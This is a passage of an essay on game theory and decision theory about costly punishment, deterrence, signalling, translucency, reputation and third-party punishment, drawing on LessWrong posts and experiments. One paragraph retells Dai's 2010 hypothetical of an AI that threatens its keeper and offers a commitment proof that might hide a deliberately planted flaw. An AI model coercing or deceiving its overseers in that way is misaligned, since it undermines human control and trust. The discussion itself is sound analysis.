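| 0.4 | −6.5 | −7 | −2.6 | −4 |

At t = 0.4, a responder does better by punishing, whatever the others do. At t = 0.2, it does better by copying the majority, so strict and lenient populations can both persist, although everyone in the strict one is much better off. In a lenient population, punishing just over two thirds of the time instead of always lowers the visibility that a lone punisher needs from 0.32 to about 0.23.

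### Deterrence without a signal

At t = 0, nobody can tell one responder from another, so a lone responder does worse by being a punisher. In a lenient population it gets −9.1 instead of −7, because offenders cheat it as often as they cheat anyone else, and punishing them lowers its payoff further. In a strict population it gets −2.6 instead of −2, because the other punishers already deter responsive offenders whether or not it punishes.

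The result changes if all responders run the same decision procedure and know this. A UDT responder then can't treat q as fixed, because it is choosing for all of them. If the procedure recommends punishing, every responder punishes, q is 1, and each gets −2.6. If it recommends leniency, q is 0 and each gets −7. The responders therefore punish and the responsive offenders stay honest, although no offender has learned anything about the responder it faces. A CDT responder, even an updateless one, holds the other responders' choices fixed and finds punishing worse in both populations.

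Not every responder has to run the procedure. If none of the others punish, more than two thirds of responders must run it. If half of the others punish for their own reasons, slightly more than a third is enough.

Offenders need to know roughly what q is, but they can often learn this even when they can't learn anything about individuals. A taxpayer doesn't know which official will review their return or how strict that official is, but may know roughly how often the authorities audit people. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, points out that the American tax authority audits on the assumption that nearly everyone would otherwise learn to cheat.

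Binmore also quotes the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who had members of the Orma, an East African people, play a game in which each player could contribute to a common pool. Her assistants immediately called it the "harambee" game, after the Swahili word for village collections that fund projects such as schools. Villages strictly enforce these contributions. Players in the experiment were not punished for keeping their money, but Ensminger suggests that they trusted each other more because the game reminded them of harambee, where people are punished for not contributing. If she is right, the players were relying on something like q that they had learned outside the experiment.

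Without a signal, deterrence also takes time to work if offenders learn q from experience, because they will keep expecting leniency for some time after a new procedure comes into use. At t = 0, each responder that adopts the procedure gets −9.1 per encounter until offenders' expectations adjust, compared with −7 from leniency. It recovers this loss only if the new practice lasts long enough.

### Threats that anyone can make

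In the 2009 discussion, a participant described a player who looks at you severely, taps a baseball bat and tells you about the people he has beaten up for cheating him. If this display worked, even someone with no intention of hitting anybody would have reason to put it on. A classical game theorist therefore ignores it, unless the man might be the sort of person who would "irrationally" carry out the threat.

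The threat can still work if some responders bluff. Suppose that 40 per cent of responders would punish and all of them announce it. If fewer than a third of the others also announce it, more than two thirds of the announcements are sincere, and responsive offenders stay honest with everyone who makes one. With any more bluffing, the announcement deters nobody. But responders gain by bluffing as long as the announcement works. A successful bluffer gets −2 because it lets the stubborn offenders go, whereas a sincere punisher gets −2.6.

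The usual remedy is a signal that bluffers gain nothing by copying. In this game, a bluffer gets −2 if offenders believe it and −7 if they don't, so sending the signal must lower its payoff by at least 5 to deter bluffing. If the signal lowers everyone's payoff equally, a responder that adopts the policy of punishing and sends the signal gets at most −2.6 − 5 = −7.6. This is worse than the −7 it would get by never punishing, so an updateless agent would not send the signal. For the signal to be worthwhile, it must lower a bluffer's payoff by over 0.6 more than a sincere punisher's, where 0.6 is the expected loss s · c from punishing stubborn offenders.

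A responder that can't help punishing gets −9.1 if others don't recognize its disposition, because it punishes all the offenders who cheat it. Recognition would raise its payoff by 6.5, so it would give up 6 to send a signal, which a bluffer would not. A signal that requires a large sacrifice can therefore identify responders that are stuck with the disposition to punish, but it doesn't give other responders a reason to acquire the disposition.

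However, a sincere punisher's signal need not be costly. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) show that signals can be honest without being costly even when the two sides' interests conflict, and they construct examples for two of the standard models of animal signalling. In the punishment game too, only the bluffer's cost has to be high.

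The economist Robert Frank thinks that emotions have this property. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, begins with blushing. A blush can give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush is an advantage in situations that require trust. He models which tastes would develop if tastes could help people commit to acts they will later find unattractive. Anger is the emotion that matters for punishment. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a review of the book in which Frank developed the idea, explains that anger can prompt people to punish a cheat even when they calculate that it isn't worthwhile. A calm person who wanted to seem dangerous would have to fake the anger, which is presumably harder than feeling it.

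### Mimics and inspectors

In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank tries to explain why honest and dishonest people coexist. If signals of honesty were perfect, defectors could cheat only other defectors. They would earn little from these low-trust deals, and honest people would displace them. Frank argues that defectors survive because it takes effort to check whom one is dealing with, and people stop checking when nearly everyone is honest.

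The same thing happens in the punishment game if inspecting a responder's policy reduces the offender's payoff. An offender who inspects can cheat only the lenient responders, which yields 4(1 − q) on average before that reduction. An offender who doesn't inspect gets an average of 4 − 6q by cheating everyone or 0 by cheating nobody. If inspection reduces the payoff by 1, it is worthwhile only when q is between 0.5 and 0.75. Below that range, punishers are rare enough that the offender does better by cheating everyone, and above it, there are too few lenient responders to be worth finding.

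Suppose responders gradually switch to whichever policy is doing better. If more than three quarters punish, nobody inspects them, so lenient responders do better and their number grows. If slightly fewer than three quarters punish, offenders start to inspect and punishers do better. The population settles at three quarters punishers and one quarter lenient responders who pass for punishers. Offenders then inspect 12 per cent of the time, the level of visibility at which the two policies do equally well. But if the share of punishers, q, falls below one half, offenders stop inspecting because punishers are too rare to be worth checking for, and punishment dies out.

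Raising the stakes makes mimicry rarer in this model. If the offender's gain and the penalty are both ten times as large and an inspection still costs 1, only 2.5 per cent of responders can pass for punishers. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) reports from a fuller analysis that, under some conditions, higher stakes lead to fewer attempts at mimicry, more effort at detection and fewer successful mimics.

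Binmore doesn't believe that people can reliably read each other's dispositions. He says game theorists call this belief the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", and he finds it in both Frank and Gauthier. Charles Darwin considered it at length in his book on the expression of emotions and rejected it for much the same reasons as game theorists do. Binmore adds that newspapers often report successful deceit.

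Newspaper reports of fraud show that visibility is well below 1, but punishing may be worthwhile at a visibility of 0.32, or even 0.12 if most other people punish. The objection succeeds only if people are hardly better than chance at recognising each other's dispositions. Reports of fraud can't show this, because nobody reports the frauds that failed to convince anyone. Binmore has a stronger argument that visible dispositions aren't needed to explain much of what people do. Most human life is repeated play, where people can enforce honesty among themselves without reading faces.

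*Emotions as strategic signals* objects to a different part of Frank's account. It argues that emotions are social signals whose meaning depends on cultural conventions, and that their function is to help people settle which game they are playing. On this view, emotions can act as commitment devices in assurance games, where each player wants to do its part if the other does, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. The responder's last move is more like a prisoner's dilemma, because the responder does better by not punishing. A display of anger could show an offender that the responder wants to punish, but it couldn't commit an unwilling responder to punishing.

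### Translucent agents

Gauthier's 1986 book *Morals by Agreement* made the idea of partial visibility familiar to philosophers. He describes people as translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. He argues that translucent people do well to become constrained maximisers, who keep agreements with those they expect to do the same.

An example shows how much translucency this takes. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Half the population are constrained maximisers and the rest are exploiters. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability a. When an exploiter meets a constrained maximiser, the exploiter fools them with probability b. A constrained maximiser gets 1 + a/2 −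 b/2 on average and an exploiter gets 1 + b, so it is better to be constrained if a is more than three times b, which can be true even if people make plenty of mistakes about each other.

In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refines the argument by working out which levels of translucency it allows, but objects that it may apply only to a single actor who joins a population that simply follows rules. The visibility model has the same limitation. The figures 0.32 and 0.12 apply to a newcomer's choice when everyone else's policy is fixed. If the others are also choosing, q depends on their choices, and a newcomer who reasons correctly may just be helping to preserve a bad custom.

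Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, doubts that translucency can do what Gauthier wants. He argues that it would be best to appear to have the useful disposition while remaining prudent. If we are too translucent to deceive anyone, it might be better to actually have the disposition, but that would not show that acting on it is rational. Lewis takes the same view of nuclear retaliation, and better lie detection doesn't affect it.

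Parfit also gives an example in which transparency helps a blackmailer. Two people are alone on a desert island and can see each other's dispositions perfectly. One plans to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb, and becomes someone who always carries out threats. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats. Punishers and blackmailers both need others to see that they will carry out their threats, so raising t makes both policies more effective.

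*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) develops a general theory of such players. In its opening example, each of two firms decides whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward and imposes a large penalty on the other firm. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. If each firm expects the other to sue on learning that it plans to sue, neither sues as long as the penalty times the probability of a leak exceeds the reward. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, any leak probability above 5 per cent is enough. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

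Their theory lets a player believe that the others would change their strategies if it changed its own, which the test for a Nash equilibrium does not allow. Unlike program equilibrium, it doesn't require the players to know each other's plans. A responder in a strict population can use this reasoning to decide whether to become lenient. It would save s · c by not punishing stubborn offenders, but it would lose t · r · h because responsive offenders would discover its leniency with probability t and cheat.

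The theory permits many outcomes because it doesn't specify which beliefs about leaks are reasonable. Suppose that everyone is rational, everyone believes that the others would remain so even if they themselves switched strategies, and so on without end. This excludes only strategies whose best result is worse than the worst result of some alternative, with the test repeated on the strategies that remain. No policy in the punishment game is excluded. Punishing can bring the responder 0, which is better than leniency at its worst, and cheating can bring the offender 4, which is better than honesty. Translucency therefore allows both successful deterrence and unpunished cheating.

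*Translucent Players* (2016) applies the theory to social dilemmas in which each player believes that the other would detect a switch of strategy with some fixed probability. These beliefs can be wrong, and people tend to overestimate how easily others can see through them. If a responder in a lenient population thinks its visibility is 0.4 when it is really 0.1, it will adopt a policy of punishing and get −8.45 instead of the −7 it could have had.

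A leak also has to reach the offender before the offender acts. After the cheating, a responder that decides not to punish no longer loses anything if the offender finds out. Translucency gives the responder a reason to have a policy of punishing beforehand, but a translucent CDT responder that knows it will change its mind later has no such policy for others to detect.

### Reputation

When a responder plays many times, others can judge from its record whether it will punish. If everyone knows which round is the last, however, backward induction still rules out punishment. In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson and, separately, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that this argument can fail if there is even a small doubt about what the responder is like.

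Suppose the responder will meet 100 responsive offenders in turn, and each can see everything that happened before. The responder has a 5 per cent chance of being a tough type that always punishes. Otherwise it is an ordinary type that punishes only for future gains.

An ordinary responder doesn't punish the last offender, so the last offender cheats unless the probability that the responder is tough exceeds two thirds. If the second-to-last offender cheats and an ordinary responder doesn't punish, everyone learns that the responder is ordinary, and the last offender cheats too. If it does punish, observers may think it is tough. When the probability of toughness before the second-to-last round is below two thirds, an ordinary responder punishes just often enough that observers who see a punishment raise that probability to exactly two thirds. Counting both types, the chance of punishment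 in that round is then one and a half times the probability of toughness before the round. The second-to-last offender stays honest if the chance of punishment exceeds two thirds, which requires a probability of toughness above four ninths before the round.

Each further encounter multiplies the required probability by two thirds. With n encounters left, including the current one, the offender stays honest if the probability of toughness is above (2/3)ⁿ. At eight encounters this is about 3.9 per cent. A responder with a 5 per cent chance of being tough therefore deters the first 93 offenders, and only the last seven are tempted. A responder with a 1 per cent chance would still deter the first 89.

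For most of the sequence, the ordinary responder does what the tough one would do, and offenders leave both of them alone. If a stubborn offender cheated early, both types would punish it, and onlookers would learn nothing about which type they had seen. Reputation therefore deters offenders without revealing the responder's disposition. An updateless responder that would punish even the last offender can serve as the tough type, but its record will look the same as a CDT responder's until the end is near, and the CDT responder benefits from being mistaken for it.

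Reputation also works only if offenders can identify the responder and learn what it did before. In a LessWrong argument about cooperating with a stranger in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, one participant suggested a register of cooperators that was 99 per cent reliable. The objection was that the register would make the one-off game part of a longer one, because its members would have a reputation to protect, and that it would not help in a game that really was the last.

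The same participant thought that evidence should distinguish real cooperators from impostors even without a record. He argued that each exchange should favour the truth a little, because a deceiver has to maintain an elaborate set of lies while an honest person can draw on any fact. His opponent asked him to assume a good liar facing someone who can't read minds. Both can be right, because the process may work but take too long. If 10 per cent of the responders who threaten punishment are sincere, and each independent piece of evidence is one and a half times as likely to come from a sincere one, an offender needs eight pieces of evidence in favour of sincerity, and none against, before its probability passes two thirds. People may look for such evidence in how a responder treats offences against others, since punishing these can also signal trustworthiness.

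### Why look at all?

Artificial agents could in principle show each other their source code instead of relying on blushes and records. Visibility would then be close to 1, and punishing would benefit the responder in all the populations where UDT recommends it. But the agent reading the code has to know that the responder is running that code, that nobody will change it before the time comes to punish, and what it will do.

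Dai raised these doubts in 2010 about the AI that threatens its keeper. The AI might offer a proof that it has bound itself to carry out the threat, but most people couldn't follow the proof, and someone who could might miss a flaw that the AI had put in deliberately. The keeper could also refuse to look at the proof. Dai soon realised that AIs could refuse too, and was puzzled about why any agent would do the work of verifying an opponent's commitment when it would be better off if the opponent couldn't commit.

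In the punishment game, responsive offenders get 0 if they always inspect responders, because a responder then gains by punishing. They get 4 if they never inspect, because a responder that chooses on its own then has no reason to punish. A single offender may gain by inspecting, as in the model of mimics, but offenders as a group do better if none of them does. Offenders who all follow UDT, and know that they all do, could choose together not to inspect, just as responders could choose together to punish.

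Someone replied to Dai that the keeper should inspect the AI's code because the AI has already committed to carrying out its threat against anyone who refuses to look. Dai asked what causal mechanism or chain of reasoning was supposed to have led him to believe this rather than the opposite. The reply only moves the problem back a step, because the keeper would have to know about this wider commitment without having looked at the code.

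In the visibility model, q determines what an offender believes before it looks. An offender who refuses to look gains nothing if most responders punish, because it expects punishment and stays honest, but it can gain from ignorance if few do. Courts solve this problem by not accepting ignorance of the law as an excuse. This works because people already expect courts to enforce the law generally, so they fear breaking a statute even if they haven't read it. A lone agent among strangers can't rely on such an expectation. This is a drawback for a punisher, but it helps the target of an unusual threat, who may benefit from being known not to read threats.

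### What silence reveals

A responder that shows its source code also reveals more than its policy of punishing. An offender might learn from the code which excuses the responder accepts, how to pass for someone too stubborn to deter, or, like the researcher in the blackmail cases, what the responder would pay to avoid. A responder may therefore want to disclose some facts and withhold others. But a clever observer will ask why it withheld something it could have disclosed.

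Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who research the theory of agents, use a card game to isolate this problem. Player A draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to player B. B then states a probability p that the card is high. B's payoffs reward accurate answers, so B states what it believes. A loses p², so it wants B to think the card is low. B can't observe A's reasoning directly but is good at predicting how A thinks.

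Suppose A draws a low card. If A shows it, B says 0 and A loses nothing. If A hides it and B has no other evidence, B says one half and A loses 1/4. An agent that updates on its card therefore shows it. But B can work out that A always shows low cards, so when A draws a high card and hides it, B says 1 and A loses 1. A's average loss is 1/2. An agent that never shows its card loses 1/4 every time.

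Showing low cards only some of the time doesn't help. If A shows them with probability x, its average loss is 1/(2(2 − x)), which rises from 1/4 to 1/2 as x goes from 0 to 1. The result depends on how A's loss varies with B's opinion. If A lost p instead of p², its average loss would be 1/2 under every policy, so secrecy wouldn't help.

An updateless agent keeps its low card hidden, although it could save 1/4 by showing it, because if it showed low cards, hiding a card would reveal that the card was high. It accepts a similar loss when it punishes a stubborn offender. In both cases, the policy helps the agent in a situation that it knows it isn't in.

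The same choice arises for a responder that can't always punish. Suppose that it can punish on three days out of four and can prove it on those days. Responsive offenders make up half the population. One in ten of them would gain 5 by cheating, and the rest would gain 4. If the responder never proves anything, everyone puts the chance of punishment at 75 per cent. That deters the offenders who would gain 4, but not those who would gain 5, who are deterred only if the chance is above five sixths. The responder loses about 0.61 a day to responsive offenders. If it proves that it can punish whenever it can, it deters all of them on those days, but on the other days the lack of proof shows that it can't punish, and all of them cheat. It then loses an average of 1.25 a day, about twice as much.

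A responder that decides each morning will offer the proof whenever it can, since this saves it 0.65 each time, but an updateless responder won't. If the updateless responder could punish on only half of the days, however, its silence would deter nobody, because even the offenders with less to gain are deterred only if the chance of punishment is at least two thirds. It should then offer the proof whenever it can and accept that offenders will cheat it on the other days.

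Conditional disclosure is a compromise available to programs that can read each other's code. A program reveals private information only to a counterpart whose code meets some condition. For example, a responder could show its full code only to programs that would not use it for blackmail. The condition has to concern the reader and not the information. If the responder refuses the same readers whether its position is strong or weak, its refusal reveals nothing about its position. But if it makes an exception when its position is strong, readers will take a refusal as a sign that its position is weak.

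## Punishing on behalf of others

So far, the responder has punished people who cheated it. A bystander who sees someone else being cheated can also punish the cheater, and this is altruistic punishment in the proper sense.

A bystander has less reason to punish than a victim does. Suppose the victim in the two-stage game can't punish, but a bystander can, at the usual loss of 3 to itself and 6 to the offender. Responsive offenders stay honest if they expect this, but their honesty saves the victim 10 and the bystander nothing. The bystander gets −s · c on average from a policy of punishing and 0 from not punishing. A selfish agent that has always known it will only be a bystander therefore doesn't punish, whichever decision theory it follows, unless somebody rewards it.

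Most agents can expect to be victims sometimes. If all bystanders run the same decision procedure, an agent that chooses to punish for strangers also determines that strangers will punish for it. Let v be the share of its encounters in which it is the victim, and suppose that it is the bystander in the rest. By the same arithmetic as before, punishing is the better policy when

v · r · h > (1 − v) · s · c.

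With r = 0.5 and s = 0.2, v must be above about 11 per cent. A UDT agent applies this test from the prior and punishes even in its last encounter. A TDT agent has updated on being the bystander this time, so it has a selfish reason to punish only if it expects to need protection later. A CDT agent treats what strangers will do for it as fixed, so it does not punish.

An updateless bystander might also punish because it cares about the victim. In the same population, it would do so if it gave the victim's losses more than 12 per cent of the weight it gives its own.

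### Second-order free riding

Agents that never punish still benefit from the honesty that other agents' punishment produces, without making the sacrifices that punishing requires. This is called second-order free riding, to distinguish it from the cheating itself, which is first-order free riding.

Economists usually study both in a public-goods game. In a typical version, each of five players can put 1 into a pool, which the experimenter triples and divides equally among the five. A player gets back only 0.6 from its own contribution, so it does better by keeping the 1, although everyone would gain if all contributed. In the best-known experiments with punishment, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing who had contributed. In *Distinguishing punishing costly signals from nonpunishing costly signals can facilitate the emergence of altruistic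 punishment*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2020) take it as established by experiment that such punishment enforces cooperation. They are puzzled by where the punishers come from, since players who contribute but leave the punishing to others earn more.

Rewarding the punishers doesn't solve this by itself. If cooperators pay into a fund for punishers, those who don't pay do better than those who do, so somebody has to reward the payers or punish the non-payers. Sharing the cost of punishment among the whole group has the same problem, because somebody has to enforce the sharing. Niu and colleagues call this the n-order social dilemma.

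The temptation not to punish is smallest where punishment is working. In the strict population of the visibility model, a responder saved only 0.6 by not punishing, and would save just 0.03 if one person in a hundred were stubborn. Even weak pressures might outweigh such a small saving. Niu and colleagues cite earlier work in which group selection and conformity keep out both kinds of free rider once punishers are common. It is harder to explain how punishment starts, because a lone, unrecognised punisher gave up 2.1 per encounter. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles argued in 2010 that punishers can spread even from small numbers if they coordinate.

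### Five bystanders

An example shows how much the decision procedure matters. Five bystanders watch an offender who will take 10 from each of them unless at least one of them punishes it now. Each bystander who punishes loses 3. They decide at the same time and can't talk to each other. Everything below is calculated from these assumptions.

Suppose first that the bystanders are selfish and choose independently, each punishing with probability p. A bystander that punishes loses 3 for certain. One that doesn't loses 10 if none of the other four acts, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁴. In equilibrium the two must be equal, because otherwise every bystander would switch to the better option:

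10(1 − p)⁴ = 3.

So 1 − p is the fourth root of 0.3, or about 0.74, and each bystander punishes with probability 0.26. The probability that nobody punishes is 0.74⁵, or about 22 per cent. Each bystander loses 3 on average, the same as it would lose by always punishing.

Now suppose that the five know they run the same procedure. Whatever probability the procedure produces, all five will use it, so each can choose the p that minimises its own expected loss when everyone adopts it:

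3p + 10(1 − p)⁵.

The average loss is lowest when 50(1 − p)⁴ = 3. Then 1 − p is the fourth root of 0.06, or about 0.495, so each bystander punishes with probability 0.505. The chance that nobody punishes is only 3 per cent, and the average loss falls from 3 to about 1.8. The bystanders are as selfish as before, but raising p now reduces each one's risk five times as fast because all five become more likely to act.

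TDT has trouble when the victim must punish, but not when a bystander must, because the bystander has seen nothing that casts doubt on the link between its choice and the others'. A CDT bystander holds the others' choices fixed, so it stays at 0.26 even among exact copies of itself.

When bystanders decide independently, punishment is less likely in a larger group. Nobody punishes 9 per cent of the time with two bystanders and 28 per cent of the time with twenty. If the twenty used a common procedure, they would fail to punish only about 1 per cent of the time.

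Real agents are rarely exact copies. Suppose each bystander thinks that any other one shares its procedure with probability ρ, and otherwise chooses without any connection to it. The equilibrium condition becomes

10(1 + 4ρ)(1 − p)⁴ = 3.

| Probability that another bystander reasons alike (ρ) | Each punishes with probability | Nobody punishes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 22% | 3.0 |
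| 0.1 | 0.32 | 15% | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 9% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 6% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 3% | 1.8 |

The benefit shrinks slowly at first, and bystanders who think there is an even chance that another reasons as they do still get most of it. But the table assumes that their estimate of ρ is correct and that nobody can tell who shares the procedure.

If people can tell who shares a decision procedure, those who don't share it can leave the punishing to those who do. Suppose three of the five share a procedure, the other two choose for themselves, and everyone knows this. If the three expect no help, each punishes with probability 0.68 and loses about 2.4 on average, while the other two never punish and lose about 0.3 each. The three would do much better if they could convince the other two that they would never punish, because the other two would then each punish with probability 0.7 and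 the three would lose only 0.9 each. This incentive would start another commitment race.

Bystanders who can tell each other apart don't need to randomise. A rule such as "whoever stands nearest punishes" stops the offender every time, at an average loss of 0.6. Agents that run the same procedure can adopt this rule without talking, as long as it occurs to all of them and they agree on who is nearest.

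### The three-player dilemma

*Decision Theory Paradox*, a LessWrong post from August 2011, showed how outsiders can exploit agents that reason alike. In its scenario, a powerful being called Omega repeatedly picks three agents at random from a population, erases their memories and gives each the source code of the other two. Each agent then cooperates or defects. An agent that cooperates gives each of the others three children, and an agent that defects gives itself two. Children are near-copies of their parent. Each agent cares only about how many children it has.

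Some of the agents follow TDT and the rest always defect. A TDT agent cooperates if at least one of the other two follows TDT.

| Group | Children of each TDT agent | Children of each defector |
|---|---|---|
| Three TDT agents | 6 | – |
| Two TDT agents, one defector | 3 | 8 |
| One TDT agent, two defectors | 2 | 2 |
| Three defectors | – | 2 |

In the second row, the two TDT agents can see that the third player is exploiting them. But if both defected, each would have two children instead of three, so they keep cooperating and the defector has eight children.

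This prevents TDT from taking over. If a share x of the population follows TDT, TDT agents average 2x(1 − 2x) more children than defectors. They therefore have more children than defectors while they are a minority and fewer once they are a majority, so the population settles at half and half. Everyone then averages 3.5 children, compared with 6 in a population of TDT agents alone. The outcome is worse with some other payoffs. If defecting gives an agent 200 children and cooperating gives each of the others 201, defectors end up outnumbering TDT agents by a hundred to one.

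The post's CliqueBots follow a cruder strategy and do better. They cooperate only when both other players are CliqueBots. From any starting mixture of the three types, they eventually crowd out both the defectors and the TDT agents. The post asks why a supposedly superior decision theory loses in a setting that looks fair.

The author confirmed one reply as the intended solution, which is that the agents did maximise their own children, as they were told to, but this is a different goal from maximising their share of the population or their number of remote descendants. In *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, the author's follow-up a week later, the agents care about distant descendants. They then cooperate only when both other players follow TDT, which drives out the defectors and gives the agents at least an even chance against CliqueBots. According to the post, this fails if the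 agents discount the future too heavily or suspect that Omega is about to stop.

This refusal is costly punishment. Two TDT agents that refuse to cooperate in front of a defector give up one child each and reduce the defector's children from eight to two. The punishment is valuable because later generations meet fewer defectors. It doesn't deter anybody, because these stubborn defectors would defect in any case.

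That value takes time to appear. Suppose Omega sorts a large, evenly split population into threes once in every generation, and the TDT agents switch to the strict policy. They average 3 children at first instead of 3.5, then about 3.4, then about 4.1, and the average keeps rising towards 6. By this arithmetic, a typical TDT agent's line is smaller for the first three generations than it would have been without the switch, and larger from the fourth onwards. An agent that cares only about its children would have fewer of them if it punished, and the benefit would go entirely to others, so it correctly decides not to punish.

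Other replies questioned whether CliqueBots are as good as they look, since they refuse to cooperate with any other decision theory, including unconditional cooperators from whom a more flexible agent could benefit. One commenter offered a short proof that no strategy beats every field of opponents. Two kinds of CliqueBot that cooperate only with their own kind can each dominate a population, and no third strategy can succeed against both. A commenter also pointed out that the order of events matters, because if Omega returns the children to the pool before drawing the next three players, an agent may play against another agent's children and so has a selfish reason to care who is having them.

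Another objection is that the puzzle assumes TDT agents will cooperate with each other because they are in the same position and will choose alike. One participant called this "good old superrationality", after Douglas Hofstadter's older idea that identical reasoners should expect identical choices. TDT agents in unequal positions might bargain for unequal shares, and nobody had specified the theory well enough to rule this out. The figures for the five bystanders also depend on the agents being in the same position.

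### Punishing to earn trust

A bystander that punishes might recover its loss if others then prefer it as a partner. This would avoid the regress of funds and payers, because people choose partners for their own benefit. Niu and colleagues argue that someone who gives a hero food or money may ultimately help free riders, whereas the hero's ally or spouse keeps the benefit. But observers must learn something from punishment that they can't learn from ordinary generosity, or generous people would have no reason to risk punishing.

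Niu and colleagues tested this by simulating a population of 100 made up of defectors, cooperators who contribute but never punish, and punishers who do both. Groups of five play the public-goods game described above. Each punisher takes 1 from every defector in its group, at a cost of 0.3 per defector. A player's reproductive success depends on its earnings multiplied by a factor that represents how much it has impressed potential partners. This factor rises with what the player has spent on contributing and punishing, and a parameter λ makes it rise faster for those who punish.

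For example, in a group of one defector, two cooperators and two punishers, each cooperator earns 1.4 and each punisher 1.1. If observers pay little attention to generosity, as in the main simulations, the formula reduces a cooperator's payoff to about 0.88. It reduces a punisher's payoff to about 0.73 if observers treat punishing like any other contribution (λ = 1), but only to about 1.02 if λ = 5, which puts the punisher ahead of the cooperator.

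The simulations followed the same pattern. Defectors dominated when nobody could punish, and cooperation hardly took hold when punishing was an ordinary signal. With λ above about 3, punishers established themselves even in a population that began with only defectors. The simulations therefore show how large the extra esteem for punishers would have to be, but they assume that esteem without explaining it.

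*Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) proposes that punishing on behalf of others can signal that the punisher is trustworthy. In its model, some people gain by honouring trust and others by exploiting it, and an observer has to choose a partner without knowing which kind they are. The punisher's loss is sometimes small and sometimes large, and it is more often small for trustworthy people. One reason is that a victim or leader may reward the punisher, and such rewards are worth more to someone who benefits from lasting relationships. Another is that trustworthy people attract more partners, who can protect them from retaliation.

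For example, suppose that 40 per cent of trustworthy people and 10 per cent of exploiters lose little by punishing, and that only these people punish. Suppose also that an observer who accepts a random partner loses twice as much on average as they gain. Trustworthy people are then four times as likely as exploiters to punish, so seeing someone punish raises the observer's ratio of expected gain to expected loss from 1:2 to 2:1. Seeing someone not punish lowers it to 1:3. The observer therefore accepts punishers and rejects the rest. These figures match the ratios in one of the paper's simulations.

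Direct help can make this signal useless. If helping is easy for 80 per cent of trustworthy people and 10 per cent of exploiters, failing to help outweighs the evidence of trustworthiness from punishing. By the same calculation, the odds that someone is trustworthy are about 0.44 to one if they punish but don't help, which makes them a losing choice of partner, and about 2.7 to one if they help but don't punish, which makes them a good one. Observers should therefore ignore punishment when they can see who helps.

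Jordan and colleagues tested these predictions with pairs of participants recruited online. One member of each pair, the signaller, first played a game with other people. In this game, one player could share money with a recipient, and an unaffected third party could pay to punish a player who didn't share. The signaller played as the potential helper, the potential punisher, or each in turn. The signaller then played a trust game with the other member of the pair, the chooser. The chooser could send the signaller money, which the experimenters tripled, and the signaller decided how much to return. Choosers could base the amount they sent on what the signaller had done earlier, and signallers knew this.

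| | Signaller could only punish (397 pairs) | Signaller could punish and help (393 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Signallers who punished | 41% | 30% |
| Extra amount sent to punishers | 16 points | 4 points |
| Extra amount returned by punishers | 8 points | −0.3 points |

The amounts are in percentage points, and the right-hand column controls for whether the signaller helped. When punishing was the only available signal, choosers trusted punishers more, and punishers were in fact more trustworthy. When signallers could also help, punishers got only slightly more trust and were no more trustworthy than non-punishers. Helping was a strong signal whether or not punishing was possible. Choosers sent helpers 39 points more than non-helpers when helping was the only signal and 37 points more when punishing was also possible, and helpers returned 25 and 22 points more, respectively.

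The choosers might have concluded that a punisher would also retaliate if cheated, which is the disposition that deters offenders. A second experiment compared the trust game with an ultimatum game, where a player should offer more to someone likely to reject a low offer out of anger. Choosers sent punishers 16 points more in the trust game, as before, but only 3 points more in the ultimatum game. Punishing for a stranger was much better evidence of being trustworthy than of being dangerous to cheat. An agent that gives something up to punish for strangers, hoping to deter offenders, could therefore gain mostly the trust of potential partners.

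### Punishing to protect oneself

A rival explanation appeared in the same month. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, argue that people punish those who mistreat others because they expect to be mistreated next. Humans evolved in small groups, where a person who cheated a neighbour today might well cheat you later. On this view, punishing for others is a form of self-defence, and people do it even in anonymous experiments because the motive doesn't adjust to anonymity. They oppose the view that people punish to keep their society cooperative, however much they personally lose by it.

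Their first study had 120 participants at a Californian university, 119 of whom provided usable data. A "dictator" divided $10 with a recipient, and a third player, the punisher, had $5 to spend on punishment. Each dollar spent removed a fifth of what the dictator had kept. Everyone made decisions as both dictator and punisher before learning their role. Dictators also made a series of choices that measured how much they would give up for the recipient and for the punisher, and punishers guessed those choices.

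How dictators treated the recipient moderately predicted how they would treat the punisher. Those who gave the recipient less also tended to value the punisher less, with a correlation of 0.43. Punishers expected dictators to value them about as highly as the recipient, and they punished more when they thought a dictator valued them little.

These results fit self-defence but don't establish it, since the punishers' guesses about themselves and about the recipient were nearly identical. A second study, with 395 usable participants recruited online, separated the two guesses. Each dictator split a dollar with each of three other players, either equally or 90 cents to 10. One group of punishers learned how the dictator had treated both them and another person. Their own treatment explained 19.4 per cent of the variation in punishment, and the other person's treatment explained 2.7 per cent,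 which was not statistically significant. Punishers who didn't know how the dictator had treated them did respond to how strangers were treated.

Krasnow and colleagues conclude that people ignore how someone treats strangers once they know how that person treats them. This conclusion is stronger than the result supports, because a real effect can fail to reach significance among about a hundred people. People may also spare a dictator who was fair to them and mean to somebody else because they are reluctant to hurt someone who has just treated them well, even if they disapprove of what that person did.

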